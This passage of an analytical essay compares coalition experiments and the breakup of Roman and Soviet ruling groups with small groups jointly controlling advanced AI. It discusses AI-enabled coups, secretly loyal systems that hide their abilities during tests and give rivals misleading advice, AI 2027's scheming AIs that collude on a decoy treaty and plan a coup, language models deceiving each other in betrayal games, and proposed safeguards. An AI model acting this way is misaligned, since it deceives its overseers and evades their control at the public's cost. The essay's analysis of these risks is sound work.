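Fights were more likely, and fiercer, when one ally had contributed much more than the other to their victory. The ally who did most of the work may think an equal split unfair, but an unequal split offends whoever gets less. Antony and Octavian may have faced this problem after Philippi, which was mostly Antony's victory. The published version by Ke, Konrad and Morath (2015) kept the findings on unequal shares, promises and contributions, so these findings are more secure than those of the earlier experiment.

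### Too strong to be chosen

A partner may also be unwelcome because of what he could do after the victory. Ke, Morath and colleagues (2021), in *Too Big to Prevail*, recruited 240 people in Wuhan, China, to play a voting game in groups of four. Three weak players had four votes each, and one strong player had either seven or nine. Any coalition with a majority of the votes won a prize. The strong player needed only one partner, while the weak players could win without him only if all three joined.

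In some sessions, players agreed on a coalition and a division of the prize together. In others, they formed the coalition first and divided the prize later, which required more than two-thirds of the coalition's votes. In a two-player coalition, a strong player with seven votes had 64 per cent of the votes, so he still needed his partner's consent. With nine votes he had 69 per cent and could keep the whole prize. A coalition of the three weak players was safer for its members, because no two of them had more than two-thirds of its votes.

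| How the players divided the prize | Strong player with 7 votes was in the winning coalition | Strong player with 9 votes was in the winning coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the coalition formed | 86% | 95% |
| Agreed afterwards | 93% | 49% |
| Agreed afterwards, with messages beforehand | 91% | 40% |

The two extra votes did not hurt the strong player when the deal was binding, but without a binding deal they nearly halved his chance of being in the winning coalition and cut his average share of the prize from 47 to 32 per cent. The weak players avoided him for much the same reason that members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 expel a fourth member with a power of 10.

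In 37 per cent of the coalitions that formed under these conditions, a weak player instead joined the nine-vote player in a pair. The strong partner offered nothing in 43 per cent of these pairs, but the weak partner still received 26 per cent of the prize on average. This was more than the theory predicts but less than the third he could have had by joining the other weak players.

Messages failed because strong players often broke their word. Those with nine votes asked for an average of 49 per cent of the prize when looking for a partner and 70 per cent once they had one. More than half of their messages about the split were untrustworthy. Weak players were right to discount these messages, though this also hurt the strong players who meant what they wrote.

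### When talking helps

Communication works better when people can make binding agreements. Shinoda and Funaki (2025), in *The Core and the Equal Division Core*, had 360 students at Waseda University in Tokyo bargain in groups of three. All three could share 120 points, or any pair could share that much or less without the third person. A deal was final once every member of the proposed group accepted it, and nobody could expel anyone later.

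Each player belongs to two of the three possible pairs, so however the three players divide 120 points, the pairs' shares add up to 240. If the amounts the pairs could earn on their own add up to more than 240, at least one pair would always gain by leaving out the third player. This was true in half of the games, and groups in those games were less likely to include everyone. When the pairs could earn only 70, 50 and 30, almost every group included all three players.

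In the Tokyo experiment, players were more likely to reach agreements that included everyone when they could send messages that all three could read. The effect was stronger when the same three people stayed together for the whole session. The messages helped players find a deal that the rules would then enforce, whereas senders in the Wuhan experiment could break their promises after getting what they wanted. The Tokyo result is therefore better evidence for outside enforcement than for the hope that partners can protect themselves by talking.

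### From students to rulers

These experiments are most useful for showing causes, because an experimenter can randomly vary a partner's strength, ambition or share of the spoils while holding the other two constant. In historical cases, the three usually vary together. The weakest players in the Hawaii experiment lost because they did not foresee a partner's next move, or gambled that the partner would not make it. The students knew everyone's exact power, so they had not misjudged their rivals' power, as Stalin's colleagues may have done. This is direct evidence against relying on foresight alone to keep a group of three together.

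The percentages do not carry over to rulers, because a student who lost everything in one game was back with full powers a few minutes later. Someone who expects to die if he loses has much more reason to refuse a risky alliance, but he also has more reason to strike first if he thinks an alliance is forming against him. In the Hawaii game, striking first brings no advantage and fighting does no damage, so it offers little evidence about which reaction would be stronger.

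Larger payments only partly solve this problem. In the 2010 version of *Brothers in Arms*, doubling the prize roughly doubled what students spent, so they risked about the same share of the prize. Bargaining experiments in poorer countries have used much larger stakes relative to income. In Slovakia, stakes worth about 62 hours of work changed people's behaviour, but in Indonesia, stakes worth about three months' spending did not change it.

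Rulers' experience also differs from that of the Hawaii students. Few rulers face the same problem a dozen times, so the students' early games seem the better comparison. But rulers have usually spent decades watching rivals rise and fall, as Stalin's successors had. They also deal with the same colleagues for years, whereas the students met new partners in every game and so gained nothing from a reputation for keeping their word.

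Elimination games between language models add little so far, because most of them make elimination compulsory. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes two such games, Survivor and Dead Last, among its 22. In *So Long Sucker*, an online post from January 2026, four models play a game from 1950 that nobody can win without betraying an ally. Neither can show whether a group would shrink if its members were free to keep it intact.

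The *So Long Sucker* results show why it is risky to generalise from short games or from one kind of player. One model, GPT-OSS, won 67 per cent of the short games but only 10 per cent of the longer ones. *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game* reports that when 605 people later played against the models, the people won 88.4 per cent of the time, even though the models used the same kinds of deception that had worked well on other models.

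None of the human experiments lets a member build up power gradually or in secret, which is how Stalin and Khrushchev overtook their colleagues. Experimenters could fairly easily add this to the Hawaii game by letting the player with 45 points of power take a few points from the others each round and showing everyone an imperfect signal of what he had done. They could then see whether the players with 20 and 35 points stopped him before he passed 50.

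## Small groups in joint control of advanced AI

People who write about joint control of advanced AI also worry about a partner who gains power gradually or in secret. The groups they imagine include a council of company heads and officials running a single national project, a few companies whose systems nobody else can match, and two states that inspect each other's data centres. Nobody has yet observed such a group, so the evidence consists of arguments and invented scenarios, which can show how a partnership might fail but not how often.

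Real events offer only partial parallels. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because hackers could have used it to attack critical infrastructure. President Trump then considered an executive order on AI. In May 2026 Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks reportedly called him to object, and the signing did not go ahead. A few people influenced who could use a powerful system and what rules would apply, but they were not partners, and the president made the decision.

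*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels to AI risks, describes how OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. More than 90 per cent of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire them and Altman. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had tried to remove him left. The board had the right to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, in large part because of the employees' threat to leave. That threat would have put much less pressure on the board if AI had been doing most of their work.

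AI already does some skilled work. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes the "rise and quick takeover of coding agents" in early 2026. Coding agents are AI systems that write software with little human help.

### Rulers who need fewer people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers. They can refuse to cooperate, which limits what he can do. If AI systems and robots did their work and obeyed only him, he would no longer need their cooperation.

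This could happen openly. A head of state might insist, as commander-in-chief, that military AI obey him. In a crisis, the armed forces might deploy AI systems before anyone had decided how those systems should respond to illegal orders from him.

One person could also take control in secret. The head of an AI company could replace his researchers with AI systems that obey him, then order those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next. Eventually armies and ministries might be using systems that seemed to serve the state but would help him seize it.

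A few people could also keep the most capable systems to themselves, perhaps citing security, and use them to design weapons, break into computers or plan a political campaign. They might not need to control a whole army. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in these fields, and its strongest versions also assume robots that can replace soldiers. Automation does not have to favour one person, since developers could train systems to follow the law. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that lagging companies might catch up and that competition might give ordinary people access to very capable AI. Still, the argument requires only that one leader gain control of enough systems, and leaders have an obvious interest in trying.

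### Colleagues without followers

Davidson and his co-authors focus mainly on a ruler's power over the public, but note that he could also replace his closest allies. This would weaken most of the protections that members of past ruling groups had against one another.

Members of ruling councils were usually safest when people outside the council would act for them. Chile's admirals had the navy behind them, and in June 1957 Khrushchev was backed by Zhukov, by the head of the KGB, and by the Central Committee members who demanded a plenum. If AI did the work of all these people, a member's power would consist mainly of his right to give the systems orders, and anyone who could cancel that right could disarm him without fighting.

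Much therefore depends on whether the partners share one set of AI systems or each have their own. Separate systems might make a partnership more stable, since a loyal AI force would not desert as Lepidus's legions did. But it would also attack another partner's forces when ordered. Antony and Octavian made peace at Brundisium because their soldiers refused to fight one another, and with obedient AI forces they would not have had that reason to negotiate.

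Partners who share AI systems are in danger if one of them controls how those systems are built. Suppose one partner runs the laboratory and the other two take advice from its AI. Forethought's researchers point out that a secretly loyal system could give its owner's opponents misleading advice and hide its real abilities during tests. In 1953 Malenkov and Khrushchev stopped talking at Malenkov's home because they feared that Beria was listening. Partners who relied on a rival's AI would have to worry about misleading advice as well as eavesdropping.

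The prospect of being replaced might also make people less willing to help a plotter. An official who knows his leader will soon be able to do without him has good reason to refuse, as farsighted members do in the model of open expulsions. But AI also reduces the number of helpers a plotter needs, and officials' reluctance protects the group only while the plotter still needs somebody's help.

### How quickly one partner could pull ahead

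Suppose three partners have powers of 3, 4 and 5. The arrangement would be stable if those powers never changed, but the strongest partner can rule alone once he has more power than the other two combined. They have 7 between them, so his power would have to grow by just over 40 per cent relative to theirs.

Now suppose his power grows by 10 per cent a month and theirs by 5 per cent. He reaches the threshold after *t* months, where

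(1.10 / 1.05)^t = 1.4

This gives a *t* of 7.2, or just over seven months.

| Month | Strongest partner | Other two combined | Strongest partner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.7 | 8.1 | 45.1% |
| 6 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 48.6% |
| 7 | 9.7 | 9.8 | 49.7% |
| 8 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 50.9% |
| 12 | 15.7 | 12.6 | 55.5% |

The weaker partners could easily miss what was happening, because their own power would be growing too. Each partner's power would rise by 80 per cent during the year they lost their independence.

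An audit every six months would give them one clear warning, at 48.6 per cent, and by the next audit it would be too late to act. Small, repeated gains are hard to resist even when they take years. The weakest might also hesitate to act on the warning, for fear of being removed next.

These growth rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the strongest partner grew by 6 per cent a month instead of 10, he would need almost three years. If three partners started out equal, the fastest-growing one would also need longer, about fifteen months at the original rates, because he would have to double his power relative to each of the others.

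In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander gives a similar example for countries. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise ninefold in ten years. It would rise by 40 per cent in about eighteen months.

AI gives some reason to expect unequal growth. A company that uses its AI systems to improve its own research can use the improved systems to speed up that research again. But rivals can copy ideas, steal software or hire away staff, which would narrow the gap. Power also depends on more than how much AI someone has. A state with nuclear weapons might still deter a partner whose AI was much better, so passing 50 per cent in the illustration would not always mean that the partner could safely seize control.

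### Agreements that AI might enforce

AI might also solve the commitment problem that has broken up many ruling groups. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* points out that states without enforceable agreements spend heavily on arms races and on monitoring one another. AI systems that could bind themselves more reliably than people might avoid much of this waste.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the nonprofit research group AI Futures Project, gives a detailed example. In one of its two endings, an American and a Chinese AI design a third system, Consensus-1, whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty. No later order or retraining can change that purpose. The two countries gradually replace their AI chips with ones that can run only treaty-abiding systems, moving at the same pace so that neither gains by backing out halfway. Once most chips run such systems,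 a government that wanted to break the treaty would first have to defeat many of its own machines.

The scenario also describes less drastic methods. Inspectors could check that chips were switched off, which would be reliable but very expensive. Sealed devices could report what each chip was doing. AI might make lie detectors work, though politicians would have reasons to resist using them. Each side would probably still hide a few chips, but a hidden data centre with 5 per cent of a country's computing power could do research at only about 5 per cent of the speed.

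Such tools would have helped in several of the Roman disputes. At Tarentum, for example, a neutral system controlling both sides' equipment could have released Antony's ships only when Octavian's soldiers arrived. Monitoring could also expose the small, secret power grabs in Svolik's model before they added up.

An AI could keep enforcing an agreement after the parties to it had died. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that human institutions change their aims partly because the people who run them die and their successors want different things. Artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human mental work, could preserve a detailed record of the founders' aims, keep many copies and compare them to correct errors. If the leading powers gave an institution built on such AI the means to defend itself, they think it could pursue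 the same aims for millions of years. An agreement enforced this way might have survived Crassus's death, but the same technology could also make a bad agreement or one person's rule permanent.

It is doubtful that AI would make promises more believable. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that systems built only to do what their owners want would have reasons to break the law for them. Two countries might agree today not to race and to share the wealth from AI later, but each would know that the winner's AI systems could help the winner get out of the agreement.

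The partners would also have to trust the enforcer. In *AI 2027*, the Chinese AI is secretly pursuing its own goals. The public treaty is a decoy for a private deal between the two AIs, and Consensus-1 enforces both. Two years later the Chinese government falls in a coup that the AIs have planned. Its leaders had accepted Consensus-1 on the advice of another AI, and they could not check either system. In a group of three, a partner with weaker technical staff could be in the same position even if no AI had goals of its own, because he would be relying on an enforcer that his rival had built.

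AI therefore seems more useful for checking facts, such as how many chips a data centre is using, than for deciding who has broken an agreement. Several parties can each check a chip count independently, but they would find it much harder to verify the loyalties of a system more capable than they are.

### The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*

In the same scenario, a leading American company called OpenBrain finds signs in 2027 that its best AI is working against it. The government and the company set up an Oversight Committee, which votes 6 to 4 to slow down. The president then shuts down the AI projects of OpenBrain's five main American rivals and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The rivals' leaders join the committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials,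 including the president.

Some members of the group consider seizing power for themselves. They hold back partly because their allies might lose their nerve and betray them, and partly because the AI might betray them. They also do not want to deceive the researchers who are trying to keep the AI safe for everyone, themselves included.

The committee requires all its members to approve any change to the Spec, the document that sets out how the AI should behave. The AI must not help anyone make unapproved changes to the goals of later systems. With help from staff and AI assistants, every member can also read the records of everyone's conversations with the AI.

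Much like the councils in Boix and Svolik's model, these records let members tell a real plot from a false alarm. During the 2028 election they also prevent anyone from secretly getting campaign advice from the AI. The members support different candidates and eventually agree to give both main parties equal access. Some do so on principle, but the possibility that a colleague will alert the press also matters.

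Requiring unanimous approval gives each member a veto, as it did in Chile. Chile's commanders also had ships, aircraft and police, but most of the committee's members have no comparable force, so their veto depends on the AI continuing to obey the rules. If someone found a way around the rules, the other members would have few other ways to stop that person. Shared records are also less useful against a majority that is willing to act openly.

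In the scenario, the public eventually demands that the committee give up control of the AI. The committee must then agree or use the AI to end democracy, possibly after purging some of its own members. A divided committee is more likely to give way, because the AI would not be working for only one side and Congress could still influence the result. The scenario predicts that the decisive struggle will happen in 2028, because the AI could foresee that later choice and its users would act early. The ending is meant as a forecast, not a recommendation.

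80,000 Hours describes a fictional council that fails without any purge. A company called Apex AI gets three of the nine seats on the council, which controls all American AI development, and also supplies its security, data analysis and AI advisers. In 2032, the president proposes blocking Apex's merger with another company, but the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal fails. The council's systems subtly favour Apex, but less advanced AI cannot detect this. By 2035, the two companies' systems draft most proposals, assess the options and determine what other members learn.

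Apex never has a majority of votes. Its position resembles Stalin's as general secretary in the 1920s. The example is more plausible than a sudden coup in one respect, because every step looks like an ordinary purchase of better software. But it assumes the other members have no independent AI good enough to check Apex's work.

### A deal between two states

In July 2026 the same research group, the AI Futures Project, published a recommendation called *AI 2040* (2026). According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. Governments would slow research, make companies reveal more about it, and spread power across more companies and countries.

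The United States and China would be the main partners. Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains that they would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and then move them all to data centres that both sides could inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. Each country would also be able to destroy the other's computing power, but would lose its own by doing so.

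In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, any unequal pair breaks up. The threat of destruction can hold such a pair together, because an attack that would destroy most of both sides' computing power makes sense only if the attacker expects to gain a great deal.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for having an elaborate punishment but no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers how to make AI that keeps learning on the job. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators do not. The American president and Xi Jinping threaten and shout at each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban. They have few agreed options between shouting and destroying each other's computing power.

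The critic also compares the threat with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect an incoming missile, but experts would probably disagree about whether an AI project had become dangerous. A country that depended less on AI might also start the destruction deliberately, because it would lose less. One of the plan's writers replied that even this arrangement, with open research and a credible threat, would be better than the existing race, and invited suggestions for better rules. That is a fair defence of trying the plan, but a minor dispute could still escalate.

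The balance of power between the United States and China is another obstacle. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a shared fear of AI does not settle which country keeps the lead. If the deal gave Chinese companies time to catch up, it would be attractive to China but unacceptable to the United States. If the United States kept a decisive advantage, China would see the deal as containment. The same problem arises in Paine's model of power sharing, where a concession that strengthens one side can make the other prefer to fight now.

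Inspection works only while powerful AI needs large data centres. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one commenter asked what would happen if researchers discovered a far more efficient method that only the two governments knew. Each government could then run superintelligent systems in secret. Alexander accepts that the deal could not last forever. The New START treaty on nuclear weapons was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. He therefore thinks the partners should achieve their aims within a decade or two.

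Even a stable partnership might not protect anyone outside it. Another commenter on the critic's essay argued that whoever carries out such a plan could always choose a version that gives outsiders no power. The two governments could restrain each other for decades and still agree to monitor everyone else's use of AI.

### Would one secure ruler be safer?

Some people who write about AI risk think a single secure ruler might be less dangerous than several rivals. Rulers have often caused suffering because they wanted other people's land or labour, feared being overthrown or believed false reports from their officials. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have fewer of these reasons. He could make everyone else rich while giving up very little himself, and get honest advice whenever he asked. Spreading such AI widely would give many more people the means to design new weapons.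 Preventing that might require surveillance so complete that it would concentrate power anyway.

The part about weapons is the stronger half of this argument. It gives a good reason not to hand the most dangerous systems to everyone, but it doesn't justify giving them to one person. The prediction about the ruler's character is much less certain. People who win struggles for power may be more ruthless than average, and nobody could correct a sole ruler who turned out badly. He could also tell his AI to flatter him. A larger group is more likely to include someone who cares about outsiders and can speak up for them, which is one reason *AI 2027* favors control passing from the committee to Congress.

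Some supporters of concentrated power would prefer a small, cooperative group to a single ruler, because the other members could restrain an exceptionally cruel one. That preference makes sense only if the group lasts. The supposed benefits of secure power begin only after the struggle for it ends. Until then, each partner has an unusually strong reason to strike first, because the winner could keep power forever. A partner who believed that one benevolent ruler would be best might easily conclude that he should be that ruler.

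### Where the comparison with past rulers breaks down

The most obvious difference is speed. In *AI 2027*, almost half a million AI researchers are working at 40 times human speed by April 2028. Each could do more than three years' work between a committee's monthly meetings. Partners in an AI project might have weeks to notice a plot, compared with the seven years Brezhnev's colleagues had to notice that he wanted to remove Podgorny, although building factories and robots would still take longer than writing software. Speed would also help the partners watching for a plot, but only if their AI were about as good as the plotter's.

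Because AIs can be copied, an AI force could be more united than a human army, and a weaker partner could more easily match a stronger rival. Lepidus's soldiers left him over a day and a night, each group deciding for itself. Copies of one AI would be more likely to obey or refuse together, so a single hidden flaw could determine the loyalty of an entire army. Pompey could not duplicate Caesar's veterans, but a partner who obtained a copy of a rival's AI could catch up almost at once if he had the chips to run it.

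Control through software can also change hands more easily than control of people. When Pinochet dismissed Leigh, the Chilean air force kept its own aircraft and officers. Someone who gained the right passwords, or changed an AI's instructions, might take over a whole military service without moving its equipment. Designers can make this harder by requiring several people to approve each change. Human armies have no exact equivalent of this safeguard, but one skilled intruder could defeat it, which is a risk that human armies don't face.

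If leaders lived much longer, death would less often break up a joint leadership or end one-person rule. The deaths of Crassus and Constantius upset the balance among the surviving rulers, while Stalin's death restored collective rule. Forethought's researchers worry that a ruler could use AI to preserve his goals far into the future, even after he died. If medicine also kept him alive much longer, his colleagues could no longer plan on outliving him.

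The most hopeful difference may be that AI depends on physical resources such as chips, electricity and data centres. Only a few companies can design or make the most advanced chips. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* warns that these dependencies could concentrate power among chip suppliers, data-centre owners and the companies that develop AI. Yet if different partners controlled these resources, each could stop the others, much as the separate Chilean services could. This protection would weaken if one partner stockpiled chips or built his own power plants, and it would be lost if the partners merged their companies for efficiency, as happens in *AI 2027*.

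### Safeguards and the failures they address

Most of the safeguards that Forethought and the scenario writers propose correspond to something that went wrong in an earlier ruling group.

| Safeguard | Earlier failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Buy military AI from several suppliers, and let no one direct enough of it to stage a coup | Octavian absorbed Lepidus's army and much of the west | One supplier may buy, hack or outgrow the others |
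| Have independent teams test AI for secret loyalties | Stalin filled party posts before his rivals saw the danger | The testers may have weaker AI than the company they are checking |
| Share the best systems and the records of their use | Soviet leaders feared what Beria knew from police files | Members may see a power grab and be unable to stop it |
| Train AI to follow the law and refuse unapproved changes to its successors | Octavian broke his promise at Tarentum without penalty | The law may be unclear, or one member may be able to change it |
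| Give legislatures and other outsiders real oversight | The triumvirs' law named nobody to settle their disputes | Outsiders may act too slowly or take one partner's side |

A dispute procedure with moderate penalties would fill the gap that critics see in *AI 2040*. For example, a partner who exceeded his agreed share of computing power might lose access to some of it for a month. The others would then not have to choose between ignoring a small breach and starting a war. The Roman cases also suggest that partners should agree in advance on a rule for replacing lost members, and that someone other than the survivors should enforce it. Pompey and Caesar never replaced Crassus, and the later Tetrarchs fought over who should fill each vacancy.

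Forethought's researchers concede that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections while taking control. They have more confidence in protections he could not remove alone, such as government oversight and conditions of use that the software enforces. The Soviet rule against one person holding the two top posts failed in 1958 because there was no one to enforce it.

The safeguards therefore need to be in place before anyone can misuse the systems. Forethought's researchers think even very powerful people would support safeguards at that stage, because none can be sure who would win a struggle for control. In the illustration with powers of 3, 4 and 5, all three partners might accept limits at the start if they did not know whose power would grow fastest. By the sixth month, the strongest would have much less reason to agree.
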